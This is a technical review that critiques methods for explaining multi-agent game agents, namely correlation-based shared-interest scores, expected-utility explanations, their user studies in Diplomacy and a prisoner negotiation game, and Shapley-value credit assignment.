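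A correlation of zero also doesn't mean that the agents have no effect on each other. Suppose North still supports half the time but South advances only one time in four. North's support raises South's average payoff from 1.5 to 4.5 and lowers North's own from 2 to 1, which lowers the correlation. But when North supports, an advance by South is good for both countries, which raises the correlation. The two effects cancel exactly, leaving a correlation of zero. The expected utility vectors would still show that North's support matters a great deal to South, so it helps to show the vectors and the correlations together, as Orner and colleagues usually do.

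The coefficient is also symmetric, so a pair of agents gets a single number even when only one of them helps the other. Different entries can repeat the same information. One screen from Communicate Out of Prison gave agent A a friendliness score of −0.484 with B and +0.484 with C. For one of A's possible messages, the same screen showed average sentences of 2 years for B and 18 for C, which add up to 20. Apparently either B or C went to prison for 20 years in every run while the other went free. If so, A's correlation with B has to be the exact opposite of its correlation with C, and the second score adds no information. The correlation also doesn't measure whom A trusts, since A wrote to C that B had "been straight with me" even though A's score with B was negative.

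### Covariation of interests

Orner and colleagues compare SICA to covariation of interests, a concept from social psychology. It is the extent to which outcomes that are good for one person are also good for the other. The concept is part of interdependence theory, which Harold Kelley and John Thibaut proposed in 1959 as an account of how people's outcomes depend on each other's actions as well as their own. Orner and colleagues cite *Interdependence theory*, a handbook chapter by Balliet and van Lange (2015), for this concept.

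The analogy is fair, but covariation of interests is a property of a situation, while SICA also depends on what the agents are likely to do in it. If all four cells of the North and South game count equally, the correlation is 0.32. With the policies in the examples above, it is +1, 0.57 or 0, although the payoffs stay the same. To find out whether the game itself gives two agents common interests, one could recalculate the correlation under several policies and see how much it changes.

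The theory also separates whether people's interests agree from how much they depend on each other. Pearson's coefficient discards how much the chances of winning vary. Two powers whose chances vary together by a thousandth can have a correlation of 0.9, while two whose chances vary by a tenth can have a correlation of 0.5, even though the second pair has far more at stake. Showing each power's standard deviation next to the correlations would restore this information.

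Researchers had used correlation on artificial agents before. *Definition and properties to assess multi-agent environments as social intelligence tests* (2014) used correlations between expected rewards to describe possible test environments for agents. Orner and colleagues developed SICA independently but acknowledge its similarity to a technique that Zhang, Yang and colleagues presented in *Coordination Between Individual Agents in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021). That technique measures how closely individual agents are connected, using Pearson's coefficient and two rank-based coefficients, Spearman's and Kendall's. During training, the program drops messages between weakly correlated agents, and the agents receive a reward that depends on the correlations. Zhang and colleagues report better results than existing methods in four environments that mix cooperation and competition.

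Their correlations can therefore influence what agents learn to do, whereas SICA, like SBUE, only describes the agents' play afterwards.

Orner and colleagues note that other measures of association could replace Pearson's. The choice can affect whether two agents appear indifferent or mildly hostile to each other. In the example where the Pearson correlation between North and South is zero, Spearman's coefficient, which replaces each payoff by its rank, is −0.19 if eight runs match the probabilities exactly.

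### A test against human judgement

People who play these games have opinions about who is friendly and who is hostile, and they may have a special aptitude for judging this. In *Functional Interdependence Theory*, Balliet, Tybur and Van Lange (2016) ask which psychological adaptations might have evolved in response to the kinds of interdependence that Kelley and Thibaut described. Orner and colleagues expected SICA to match human opinions as long as the agents play like humans.

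The researchers generated 30 Diplomacy positions from different stages of the game, with supply centres divided more unequally in some than in others. A strong player and an intermediate player imagined playing one of the powers in each position and named the two most friendly and two most hostile other powers, leaving the second place empty if they were undecided. For Risk, the researchers themselves chose the top friend and top enemy in 12 four-player positions.

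The program then ranked the other players by their SICA values, from high to low for friends and from low to high for enemies. Mean average precision (MAP@K) measures how close the human choices are to the top of the ranking. Suppose a player names Italy and Russia as enemies, and the ranking begins with Italy, Germany and Russia. Precision is 1 at Italy and 2/3 at Russia, because two of the first three powers are named enemies. The score for this position is the average of these, 0.83, and the final score is the average over all positions. In Risk, where only one of the three opponents is the named player, a random order scores (1 + 1/2 + 1/3)/3, or 0.61, on average.

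Orner and colleagues also ranked the powers by their number of supply centres, a rough measure of strength, and used each annotator's choices to predict the other's. Each annotator ranked only two powers, so the score for agreement between the annotators is a range.

| Whose choices | Random order | Supply centres | SICA | Other annotator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong player, enemies | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.85–0.87 |
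| Strong player, friends | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.71–0.74 |
| Intermediate player, enemies | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.81–0.83 |
| Intermediate player, friends | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.70–0.74 |
| Researchers (Risk), enemies | 0.61 | – | 0.81 | – |
| Researchers (Risk), friends | 0.61 | – | 0.72 | – |

SICA did better than both a random order and the supply centres in every comparison. Orner and colleagues conclude that SICA agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. This is roughly true for the intermediate player. But the strong player is presumably the better judge, and the intermediate player's choices predicted the strong player's better than SICA did, for both friends and enemies.

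The samples are small. The score of a random order typically varies by about 0.04 over 30 Diplomacy positions and by about 0.08 over 12 Risk positions. SICA's lead over the supply centres ranges from 0.06 to 0.20, and the 0.06 for the strong player's friends could easily be luck. Its lead of 0.11 over a random order for friends in Risk could easily be luck too. The Risk annotators had also designed the method.

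The Diplomacy network plausibly resembles people closely enough for such a comparison. Anthony and colleagues measured how often nearby powers were at peace, and how strongly conflict between two powers in one round of moves correlated with conflict in the next. Their training made peace less common but left conflicts about as persistent. The trained network therefore seems to fight more powers, but to keep fighting the same ones from one turn to the next.

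The test doesn't show whether either the annotators or SICA identified friendliness in the sense of one power helping another. A person who sees two small powers on either side of a large one may call them friends because they have the same problem. If SICA pairs them for the same reason, the test still counts the pairing as agreement with the annotator.

### Swapping a personality

In Communicate Out of Prison, Orner and colleagues could change the agents without changing the rules. They expected SICA to reflect the usual alliance of the politician and the simple-person against the con-artist, and it did. When they replaced the con-artist with a second politician, the new correlations indicated a balance of cooperation and competition among all three agents.

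The announcements from 40 games with the new line-up are equally balanced. The first politician accused the simple-person alone 21 times and the second politician alone 14 times. The second politician accused the first 18 times and the simple-person 16 times. The simple-person accused one politician 20 times and the other 17 times.

This is better evidence for SICA than the first result alone. Only the agents' instructions changed, not the payoffs, so this shows that the correlations respond to policies. But the researchers tried only one swap, between two line-ups they had designed to behave very differently, so the result doesn't show how well SICA detects a slight change in who sides with whom.

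### Correlations that the rules produce

In a game where the players' utilities always add up to the same total, some of the correlations have to be negative whatever the players do. The total never varies, so its variance is zero. The variance of a total equals the sum of the individual variances plus twice the sum of the covariances. If all *p* players have the same variance σ² and *r̄* is the average correlation between pairs, then

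0 = *p*σ² + *p*(*p* − 1) · *r̄* · σ², so *r̄* = −1/(*p* − 1)

For two players, the average is −1. SICA is therefore useless in chess, since a player who wins politely and one who humiliates the opponent both have a correlation of −1 with their opponent. *Definition and properties to assess multi-agent environments as social intelligence tests* includes a similar predator-prey game, in which a predator's reward is always the opposite of the prey's. The correlation is −1 between predator and prey and +1 between two predators, whichever agents play.

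For seven players, the average is −1/6, or −0.17. *The Axiom of Consent (2026)* gives the same expression as the lower limit for any group of agents whose pairwise correlations are all equal, which is −1/3 for four agents. Seven powers therefore can't all be strongly opposed to one another in SICA's terms, even if they fight fiercely.

Whether this applies to the Diplomacy network depends on its value function. The results it learned to predict add up to 1 across the seven powers in every game. Anthony and colleagues describe the network's outputs as "value logits", raw scores that a further step normally converts into probabilities. If that step covers all seven powers together, their estimates add up to exactly 1. If it doesn't, they should still add up to roughly 1 if the network has learned its task well. Discounting multiplies every power's value by the same factor, so it doesn't change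 the argument. Anyone with the simulated utilities could check this by adding up the rows.

Participants saw values small enough for this to matter. One display of Austria's shared interests included 0.08, −0.16 and −0.36. The −0.16 is almost exactly the average for seven equally variable powers, though a reader would probably take it as slight hostility. The 0.08 is above that average, so it suggests more common interest than a number so close to zero normally would.

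Subtracting −0.17 from every value would be a crude correction, because powers differ in strength. A better baseline comes from the Dirichlet distribution, a standard model for dividing a fixed total at random without special ties between any of the recipients. If powers *i* and *j* have average chances of winning *m*ᵢ and *m*ⱼ, their correlation in this model is

baseline = −√[ *m*ᵢ*m*ⱼ / ((1 − *m*ᵢ)(1 − *m*ⱼ)) ]

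This baseline is again −0.17 for seven equal powers. It is −0.41 for two strong powers with chances of 0.4 and 0.2, and −0.05 for two weak powers with chances of 0.05 each. Strong powers look hostile to each other even if neither singles the other out, so the useful number is the difference between SICA and the baseline.

The annotation test could not detect an error that shifts all of Austria's values equally, because it depends only on their order. Differences in strength between powers do affect the order, and may have helped SICA. Supply centres alone scored 0.74 for the intermediate player's enemies, so this player seems to have regarded strong powers as hostile. Orner and colleagues note that SICA needs no knowledge of supply centres, but strength can still affect the values it calculates.

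Communicate Out of Prison doesn't have a constant total, but it comes close in practice when two agents unite and the third serves 20 years. If each of the three pairs forms equally often, all three correlations are −0.5, the lowest value they can have at once. Agents in this position compete for two places outside prison, so each has a strong interest in which pair forms, though Orner and colleagues had predicted "a higher degree of indifference" for the line-up with two politicians.

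### Two victims of one attacker

Other agents can create correlations between two parties that don't interact. Suppose Italy attacks both Austria and Turkey in half the runs and leaves both alone in the other half. An attack lowers each victim's chance of winning from 0.15 to 0.10. The correlation between Austria's and Turkey's chances of winning is +1, even though they never help each other. Now suppose Italy always attacks exactly one of them, chosen by a coin toss. The correlation becomes −1, although neither has changed its behaviour towards the other.

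The proviso about influence does not help here, because Austria and Turkey are neighbours and could easily affect each other's prospects, even though they didn't in these runs. The positive value correctly reflects their shared interest in Italy's restraint, which might lead them to cooperate later, but it is not evidence that they are cooperating now.

One remedy is to remove the variation that comes from Italy. The program could fix Italy's orders, run many simulations and calculate the correlation between Austria and Turkey, then repeat this for Italy's other likely orders and average the results. In both examples, nothing would vary once Italy's orders were fixed, so the apparent friendship and enmity would both disappear.

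In a constant-sum game, controlling for Italy's utility instead would make things worse, even though the program already has this number and the standard formula for a partial correlation could be used. With three players, fixing Italy's share leaves a fixed amount for the other two, so the partial correlation between Austria and Turkey is always −1. With seven players, controlling for Italy's utility shifts the average correlation for equally variable powers from −1/6 to −1/5.

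Even with Italy's orders held fixed, a correlation doesn't show whether Austria is helping Turkey or Turkey is helping Austria. To find out, the program has to change only Austria's action and measure the effect on Turkey, which is what comparing two expected utility vectors does.

### Too little variation, and too many turns

A correlation is undefined when either quantity never varies. If North always holds, its payoff is 2 in every run, and the formula divides zero by zero. A program should report this as "no variation" rather than as zero. Users will read a zero as indifference, when North may be refusing to help because of what South is likely to do.

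This problem also affects alliances that almost never fail. Suppose that in every game one player gets 20 years in prison and the other two go free. The politician and the simple-person unite against the con-artist in 85 per cent of games, and each of them goes to prison in 7.5 per cent. The politician's correlation is then −0.08 with the simple-person and −0.68 with the con-artist. The ranking is right, but the firmest partnership in the game has a value close to zero, because the partners go free together so regularly that only the exceptions contribute. The correlation could be positive only if both partners went to prison together in some games. Listing how often each pair goes free would describe such an alliance much better.

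Anthony and colleagues tested their Diplomacy networks at a temperature of 0.1, which makes a network stick closely to its preferred orders. Orner and colleagues ran the network at a temperature of 1, which makes play more random. This gives SICA more variation for calculating correlations, but the alliances it measures are those of the more random play. Calculating the correlations at both temperatures would show whether the same alliances appear at 0.1.

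In Risk, the hand-written scores could produce constant estimates if the simulation stopped after a single step. Orner and colleagues avoided this by letting every player act once and scoring each position along the way, which also takes the other players' policies into account. But their simulation routine pools the utilities from all steps before calculating the correlation, so a change over time that affects every player can look like an alliance.

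Suppose two players compete for the same territory while both receive reinforcements each turn. In two simulated games, their scores are as follows.

| | Player A | Player B |
|---|---|---|
| Game 1, after turn 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Game 2, after turn 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Game 1, after turn 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Game 2, after turn 2 | 8 | 6 |

Within each turn, one player gains at the other's expense, so the correlation between their scores is −1. Across all four rows, the correlation is +0.72, and the players appear to share interests, because both received armies and both scores grew.

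The program can avoid this by calculating a separate correlation for each turn, or by subtracting each player's average for that turn before combining the rows. Separate correlations would also show whether a partnership is likely to last. Two powers might have a positive correlation this turn and a negative one three turns later, after they have eliminated a common enemy, and pooling the turns could hide the change. Because positions from the same game tend to resemble each other, a hundred games of five turns give 500 rows but considerably less information than 500 independent games.

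## Whether the explanations help people and language agents

Orner and colleagues tested their explanations on people in two studies, one for Diplomacy and one for Communicate Out of Prison, then repeated much of the second with GPT-4 as the reader. In all three studies, readers often moved towards the option the explanation favoured, but it is less clear that they came to understand the agents better.

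### Diplomacy players

For the first study, Orner and colleagues recruited 26 people who knew the rules of Diplomacy, 24 of them men. They excluded three who failed a basic knowledge test or gave inconsistent answers, which left 23. On each of three boards, participants played one power and compared two sets of orders, an "original strategy", which had the higher expected utility, and an alternative labelled "Dan's strategy". They rated their agreement with statements such as "I will choose the original strategy" from 1 to 5, read an explanation, and then rated the statements again.

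Each board came with a different explanation. One showed the other powers' likely replies as arrows on the map. Another showed the expected utilities (SBUE) and the correlations between powers (SICA) as coloured tables, and the third combined all of these. The researchers rotated the boards, the explanations and their order so that no explanation benefited from an easy board.

| Answer and expected change | Explanation | Changed as expected | Changed the other way | p-value |
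|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to choose the better strategy (rise) | Likely replies | 57% | 17% | 0.005 |
| | Utilities and shared interests | 65% | 9% | 0.001 |
| | Combined | 65% | 0% | 0.001 |
| Willingness to choose the worse strategy (fall) | Likely replies | 52% | 13% | 0.012 |
| | Utilities and shared interests | 43% | 0% | 0.004 |
| | Combined | 57% | 13% | 0.007 |
| Reported understanding of effects on allies and enemies (rise) | Likely replies | 23% | 5% | 0.102 |
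| | Utilities and shared interests | 36% | 5% | 0.021 |
| | Combined | 41% | 5% | 0.012 |

Every result is statistically significant except the one for reported understanding after participants saw the likely replies alone. Orner and colleagues note that improvements in understanding were nearly twice as common when participants also saw the utilities and correlations. But only 22 people answered this question, so the percentages correspond to five, eight and nine people. Even if the four extra people under the combined explanation were the only ones who responded differently to the two explanations, an exact test would give a p-value of 0.125. The study therefore doesn't establish that the tables improve understanding more than the arrows do.

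The table also contains nine tests, and a strict correction for that many would lower the threshold for significance from 0.05 to about 0.0056. All three results for willingness to choose the better strategy would remain significant, but none of the results for understanding would. The evidence that explanations changed people's choices is therefore considerably stronger than the evidence that they improved understanding.

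Participants also rated each explanation on seven properties, including detail, completeness and how far it increased their confidence. The combined version had the highest average rating on all of them except simplicity. Orner and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was too small to detect significant differences on individual properties. The combined version contains everything in the other two, so it will naturally seem more detailed and complete, and less simple.

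### Students reading a negotiation

The second study had 38 participants, all graduate students of computer science who had not taken part in the first. Each student read one to three unfinished games of Communicate Out of Prison from the position of one agent, A, including A's private messages with B and C, and then compared two messages that A might send next. The number of games varied because students could stop early.

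The explanation showed every agent's average prison sentence after each message and, under the heading "friendliness analysis", A's SICA values with B and C. Orner and colleagues left out the likely replies, partly because of the Diplomacy results and partly because the most likely conversation can be misleading. Before and after reading the explanation, students rated three statements: that message 1 was better than message 2, that B was more trustworthy and friendly than C from A's point of view, and that they understood how the messages influence B and C.

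The answer moved towards the message with the higher expected utility in 73 per cent of cases and away from it in 5 per cent. Views on which agent was friendlier changed in the predicted direction in 59 per cent of cases and in the opposite direction in 9 per cent. Reported understanding of the messages' influence rose in 30 per cent of cases and fell in about 8 per cent. The p-values for these three results are 3 × 10⁻⁹, 5 × 10⁻⁷ and 0.001, respectively.

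Students changed their choice of message far more often than they reported understanding its influence better. Some may have started with the highest rating for understanding, so they could not report an improvement. Others may have followed the numbers without understanding the influence any better.

These percentages count answers, and one student could give up to three. A p-value as low as 3 × 10⁻⁹ is hard to obtain from 33 people, so the test probably treated every answer as independent. In the worst case, each student always reacts the same way, which leaves only 33 independent reactions. About 24 students would then have moved towards the better message and one or two away from it, which is still strong evidence. For reported understanding, about ten would have improved and two or three declined. A sign test gives a p-value of 0.04 if two declined and 0.09 if three did.

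The researchers excluded five of the 38 students because they did not agree with the statement "I believe I understand the explanation". That is reasonable for testing whether an explanation helps people who can follow it, but a typical user may be less comfortable with correlations than a graduate student of computer science. Including the five would lower the three percentages from 73, 59 and 30 to about 63, 51 and 26 if they had read as many games as the others and never changed their answers.

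### GPT-4 as the reader

In the third study, Orner and colleagues gave GPT-4 one of the three personalities and asked which of two messages it would prefer to send. They used one pair of messages for each personality. They drew two of the pairs at random from simulated games and wrote the third, for the simple-person, by hand. The two messages in the handwritten pair differed only in the recipient. GPT-4 made each choice 100 times without an explanation and 100 times with the SBUE and SICA values in its prompt. In half of these runs, the message with the higher expected utility came first.

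| | Chose the better message when it came first | Chose the better message when it came second | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanation | 141 of 150 | 0 of 150 | 141 of 300 (47%) |
| With explanation | 146 of 150 | 129 of 150 | 275 of 300 (91%) |

Without an explanation, GPT-4 chose whichever message came first in 291 of 300 runs. Because each message came first half the time, this strong preference produced the 47 per cent, which looks like the result of an agent with no preference. With the explanation, GPT-4 chose the first message in 167 runs, or 56 per cent. The remaining preference for the first message came mainly from the politician, which chose the better message in 36 of 50 runs when that message came second. The con-artist did so in 43 and the simple-person in all 50.

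GPT-4 did not show this habit in a further test that used the friendly and hostile messages from the SBUE comparison. Even without an explanation, it always picked the friendly one. Orner and colleagues infer that the order matters when the agent is nearly indifferent between the messages. If so, an explanation helps GPT-4 most when it has little other reason to prefer either message.

They report a p-value below 10⁻⁵, but the 600 runs repeat only three decisions. The runs show convincingly that the explanation changed GPT-4's choice in these three cases. They are much weaker evidence of how often it would do so with new messages. Testing a hundred pairs with a few runs each would give a better estimate of that.

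The researchers also asked GPT-4 to justify its choices, to check that it took the explanation into account. In one justification, GPT-4 cited the friendliness score and the higher expected reward, and added that the message suited its personality. This shows that GPT-4 can refer to the numbers in its prompt, but not how much each of the three reasons contributed to its choice. It could have written the same justification if the expected reward alone had determined the choice.

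### What a change of mind can show

In all three studies, the explanation favoured the option with the higher estimated utility. The simulations that produced the explanation also determined which option counted as better. A reader could therefore get every choice right by picking the option with the larger number for the acting agent, without considering the effects on everyone else.

This leaves the distinctive part of the method largely untested. SBUE differs from ordinary advice by showing how an action affects the other agents, but no group of participants saw only the acting agent's utility. If "A will serve 6 years after this message and 14 after the other" influenced as many students as the full explanation did, then showing B's and C's prison sentences would have had no effect on their choice.

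The question about friendliness has a similar weakness, because the explanation shows the answer. A student who saw A's negative score with B and positive score with C, and then rated C as friendlier, may have reinterpreted the whole conversation or may have copied the score. A's own messages favoured B, so a student who relied on the conversation could easily have reached the opposite answer.

The measure of understanding is also weak, because participants rated themselves. They did not have to predict what an agent would do next or in a changed position. No control group answered the questions twice without seeing an explanation, so some of the changes may come from participants having a second chance to think or guessing what the researchers hoped to see.

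The main limitation that Orner and colleagues acknowledge is that so little research exists on explaining mixed-motive games that comparison with an established baseline is difficult. They offer their own simple methods as baselines for later work. They also note that most participants were men, which they attribute to the groups they recruited from; 85 of the 87 players at the 2014 Diplomacy world championship were men. The lack of an established method explains why they had no rival method to compare with, but they could still have shown some participants only the acting agent's utility, or an explanation with the wrong numbers.

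### Persuasive and accurate explanations

An explanation is accurate if its claims about the agents are true, and persuasive if it changes what its reader believes or does. The two user studies measured persuasion. Suppose the researchers had swapped the scores of B and C on every screen, and 59 per cent of answers had still moved towards the agent shown with the higher score. The original result would then show only that students believe the scores. Believing them is sensible if they are reliable, but the evidence for that has to come from elsewhere.

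Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, ran an experiment with this kind of control, though not with agents in a game. They gave high-school graduates difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems, along with a language model's answers. Each participant judged eight answers, four correct and four wrong, and earned $0.25 for each correct judgement. The experiment had five groups of 25 participants. Some saw only the answer, others also saw the model's reasoning or a summary of it, and two groups read an explanation written afterwards.

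Participants who saw only the answer accepted 61 per cent of the correct answers and, the published figures imply, about 53 per cent of the wrong ones. An explanation that argued for the answer raised these shares to 75 and about 58 per cent. Compared with the answer alone, an explanation that argued both for and against it raised acceptance of correct answers to 68 per cent and lowered acceptance of wrong ones to about 47 per cent.

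Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided explanations persuade without informing. Their results fit this conclusion, but each condition had only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so a measured difference between two conditions is typically off by about 7 percentage points. The 5-point rise in accepted wrong answers could be due to chance. The 11-point gap between the one-sided and two-sided explanations is stronger evidence, but still not conclusive.

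An SBUE explanation could also include a case against the favoured option, because averages hide the runs in which it turned out badly. For example, the program could report that A goes to prison in 30 per cent of the simulated games after the favoured message, and show one of those conversations.

Researchers could also easily build a control with misleading explanations, because the format of these explanations is fixed. They could keep the tables and headings of an SBUE screen and change only the numbers. *When AI Persuades* (2026) describes a similar study, which compares correct answers and valid explanations with wrong answers that an AI justifies using the same template.

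### Questions with right answers

*Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) argues that ratings reveal users' opinions of an explanation and cannot establish whether it works. It recommends giving users tasks with right or wrong answers, such as predicting an agent's next action, choosing its goal from a list, or finding a change to the situation that would make it act differently. But some next actions are easy to guess without an explanation, and an explanation that mentions the next action gives the answer away. To test whether users can identify an agent's goal, researchers need several agents trained on different rewards.

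Kraus has since co-authored a study with questions of this type, *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2025). It explains the behavior of robot teams in which each robot acts on what it can observe locally. The summaries show which robots carry out each task and which tasks must come first. Twenty participants used both these summaries and a baseline, in varying order, to answer questions such as whether one task must always precede another, and earned a bonus for correct answers. On average, they answered 4.25 of 6 questions correctly with the new summaries and 3.1 with the baseline.

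Their ratings hardly reflected this. Participants already knew how many questions they had got right when they rated the summaries, yet they rated the new ones significantly higher only for completeness. In a second study with 21 participants, Boggess and colleagues tested answers to questions about when robots do a task, why they don't, and what they do next. Participants' predictions were more accurate with these answers, and all seven ratings improved. Ratings can therefore match understanding in one study but miss a clear difference in another, so they are a poor substitute for measuring understanding.

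No established baseline existed for these robots either, so Boggess and colleagues built one by applying an older single-agent method to each robot separately and showing the results side by side. This provided a comparison, but it may have made their own method look good, since the baseline left users to work out how the robots cooperated.

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, found a sharper split between what people like and what helps them. In their study, 29 participants watched two artificial agents, a medic and an engineer, search a building for victims. Participants predicted an agent's next move, read an explanation, and predicted again. Some explanations came from a language model given simple rules fitted to the agent's behaviour, and others came from the same type of model given only examples of that behaviour.

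The odds of a correct prediction were about 14 times higher with the rule-based explanations than with the example-based ones, and four times higher than with no explanation. These ratios suggest that the example-based explanations made predictions worse than no explanation did. Yet participants showed no significant preference between the two kinds of explanation. In interviews, some admitted that an example-based explanation didn't fit the agent's strategy but liked it as much or more, because it could have been right for a different agent. Participants also couldn't reliably identify false statements.

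This result matters for SBUE because an account of who benefits can sound right for many agents. "Austria supported Turkey because they share an enemy" sounds plausible whether or not the enemy affected Austria's choice. Zhang and colleagues caution that their explanations may not represent the agent's actual decision process, even when they help people predict the agent's behavior.

Both of these studies used agents that work together. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* comes closer to mixed motives, because its cars each have their own destination. Its evaluation covers ten driving scenarios and includes predictions of a car's goal and next action. With the new explanations, the accuracy of goal predictions rose by 23 per cent for four of the five language models that produced the explanations. But another language model made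 these predictions, and GPT-4's tendency to choose the first message is one reason to doubt that a language model's errors resemble a person's.

### A study that would test understanding

Communicate Out of Prison would suit such a test because the researchers can run each game to its end. Participants could read an unfinished game and an explanation of one possible message, then predict whom each agent will accuse if A sends a different message. They could not copy the answer from the screen, and the researchers could check their predictions against repeated simulations. The games would have to mix several line-ups of personalities, because in the usual one the politician tends to accuse only the con-artist. Anyone who noticed this would be right about the politician 88 per cent of the time without an explanation.

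Four groups would separate the possible effects.

- One group reads only the conversation.
- One group also sees A's own expected sentence after the explained message.
- One group sees the full SBUE and SICA explanation.
- One group sees the full explanation with the numbers for B and C swapped.

If the full explanation helps people understand the other agents, the third group should predict better than the second, and the fourth should do worse than the third. If all four groups predict equally well but the third and fourth are more confident, the explanation is only persuasive. If each prediction has two possible answers and the explanation raises accuracy from 50 to 65 per cent, detecting the difference reliably takes about 170 independent predictions per group, and more if each person makes several. With 33 participants divided into four groups, the researchers would probably miss this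 improvement.

Asking people to predict accusations tests whether they know what the agents will do. To test whether they know an agent's goal, researchers could train one Diplomacy network to maximise only its own result and another to maximise its own result plus half of Turkey's, then ask participants which network played Austria. Researchers would need to choose the positions carefully, because where both networks would support Turkey, even a participant who understands the utilities perfectly might have to guess.

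## Crediting an agent for its effect on others

SBUE shows what a single action does for every player. Other methods score each agent on how much it contributed to a result or helped the agents around it. Most build on the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 as a fair way to divide what a group earns together.

### Dividing a team's result

Suppose three robots harvest apples. The picker gathers 6 boxes a day on its own and 12 with the ladder-holder. The carrier adds to the harvest only when both of the others are there, raising the total to 18. Without the picker, the other two gather nothing.

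One way to measure a robot's contribution is to remove it and count how many fewer boxes the team harvests. The team loses 18 boxes without the picker, 12 without the ladder-holder and 6 without the carrier. These losses add up to 36, twice the harvest, because a box that needs two or three robots is counted once for each of them. The Shapley value avoids this overcounting by adding the robots one at a time. Each robot gets credit for the extra boxes the team harvests when it joins, and its score is the average of this credit over all the orders in which the robots could join.

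| Order of joining | Picker | Ladder-holder | Carrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picker, ladder-holder, carrier | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Picker, carrier, ladder-holder | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| Ladder-holder, picker, carrier | 12 | 0 | 6 |
| Ladder-holder, carrier, picker | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Carrier, picker, ladder-holder | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| Carrier, ladder-holder, picker | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 11 | 5 | 2 |

For *n* agents, the score of agent *i* is

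φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! · (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] · [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

where the sum runs over every group *S* that leaves out *i*, and *v*(*S*) is what that group earns. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of *S* join before *i*.

The scores always add up to what the whole team earns. An agent that never makes a difference gets zero, and two agents that always make the same difference get the same score. If the robots also pick pears, each robot's score for the whole harvest is the sum of its scores for apples and for pears. No other formula has all four properties.

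The number of groups doubles with every additional agent, so 20 agents form more than a million. Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez (2021), in *Collective eXplainable AI*, therefore estimate the scores for teams of learning agents by sampling. They draw a random group, play one game with the agent and one without it, and average the difference in the team's reward over many pairs of games. They point out that the result describes an agent's average contribution over many games and cannot explain any particular action. For example, a user might learn from the score that a robot adds an average of 5 boxes a day, but not what it achieved by moving the ladder at noon.

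### When each player has its own payoff

The formula needs a single number *v*(*S*) for each group. The robots' shared harvest provides one, but each player in Diplomacy has a separate result. These results always add up to 1, whichever powers join the group, so using their sum as *v*(*S*) gives every power a score of zero, even if Austria's support won the game for Turkey.

The total does vary in Communicate Out of Prison, but it doesn't show who gained. A message that saves one agent ten years and adds ten to another's sentence would count as having no effect. We could instead count only the payoffs of the members of *S*, but then the result depends on what everyone else does. For example, what Austria and Turkey can achieve together depends on whether Italy attacks them.

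A researcher could instead divide one player's result at a time among the players. Let *v*(*S*) be Turkey's chance of winning when the powers in *S* follow their usual policies and a replacement policy controls the rest. The Shapley value of *v* gives each power's contribution to Turkey's chances. Repeating this for all seven powers produces a table of who contributed what to whom, without comparing one power's gains with another's. But the researcher has to choose the replacement policy, and that choice can determine whether Austria appears to have helped or harmed Turkey.

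### The choice of replacement

A farmer can take a robot out of the orchard, but if the agent playing Austria is removed, something else has to move its armies. Heuillet and colleagues consider replacing a missing agent's actions with those of another agent in the group, with random actions, or with no action.

*MACIE* (Multi-Agent Causal Intelligence Explainer), a program by Weinberg (2025), fits a statistical model to recorded games, uses it to simulate games in which some agents act at random, and calculates Shapley values for the joint outcome. A positive score means that the agent did better than random play would have done in its place. Weinberg describes the random replacement as showing what would have happened if the agent had learned nothing, although the agents in the tests follow simple "greedy" rules at set skill levels.

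The tests cover 90 episodes in four small environments with two or three agents each, and seven of the ten agents scored below zero. In the predator-prey environment, where two predators hunt together, the average outcome was 0. Replacing Agent 1 with random play raised it to 8.33. Agent 1 scored −8.33 and Agent 2 scored +3.33. Since Shapley values add up to the difference in outcome between the real team and a team of replacements, these scores imply that two random predators would have averaged 5, better than the real pair.

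Weinberg's conclusion that Agent 1's strategy interfered with the hunt is true only in comparison with random movement. If a predator standing still in Agent 1's place would have produced an outcome of −4, then compared with that predator, the same behaviour improved the hunt by 4. MACIE also lets the user choose a passive replacement or an earlier version of the agent, and this choice can change the sign of the score.

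The published signs are also unreliable because the table of results contradicts the text. All three agents in a traffic-control environment have negative scores in the table but scores above zero according to the discussion. In a navigation task, the three agents improved the outcome by 6.60 to 10.46 according to the text, but the table lists negative scores of the same size.

A random replacement is especially misleading among rivals. If Austria moved its armies at random, its neighbours could easily conquer it. Suppose Turkey's chance of winning is 0.30 beside a random Austria, 0.15 beside a competent Austria that ignores Turkey, and 0.20 beside the real Austria, which sometimes supports it. The real Austria lowers Turkey's chance by 0.10 compared with the random one, but raises it by 0.05 compared with the competent one. Almost any competent rival looks harmful next to a random one, so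 the comparison with a random Austria mainly measures Austria's skill. To find out whether Austria treats Turkey well, we should compare it with a replacement that is about as skilled and differs only in how it treats Turkey.

MACIE avoids this problem in the predator-prey environment by scoring only the two predators, who share an outcome. The score therefore leaves out the hunt's effect on the prey.

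### Carrying out actions one at a time

In *Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Selmonaj, Štrupl and colleagues (2025) developed the Intended Cooperation Value (ICV), a score that compares the other agents' situation just before and just after an agent's action takes effect. It needs neither a replacement policy nor a shared payoff. Because agents often act simultaneously, the next position shows the effects of all their actions at once, and the method separates these effects.

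1. All agents choose their actions from the current position.
2. The program draws a random order for the actions, in which the agent to be scored does not come last.
3. It carries out the actions one at a time, which creates a series of intermediate positions.
4. Just before and just after the scored agent's action, it calculates some measure ν for the agents still to act and adds up the results.
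5. It takes the difference, repeats the process at every time step, and averages over the game.

For a game of *T* steps, the score is

ICVᵢ = (1/*T*) · Σ [ ν(after *i*'s action) − ν(before *i*'s action) ]

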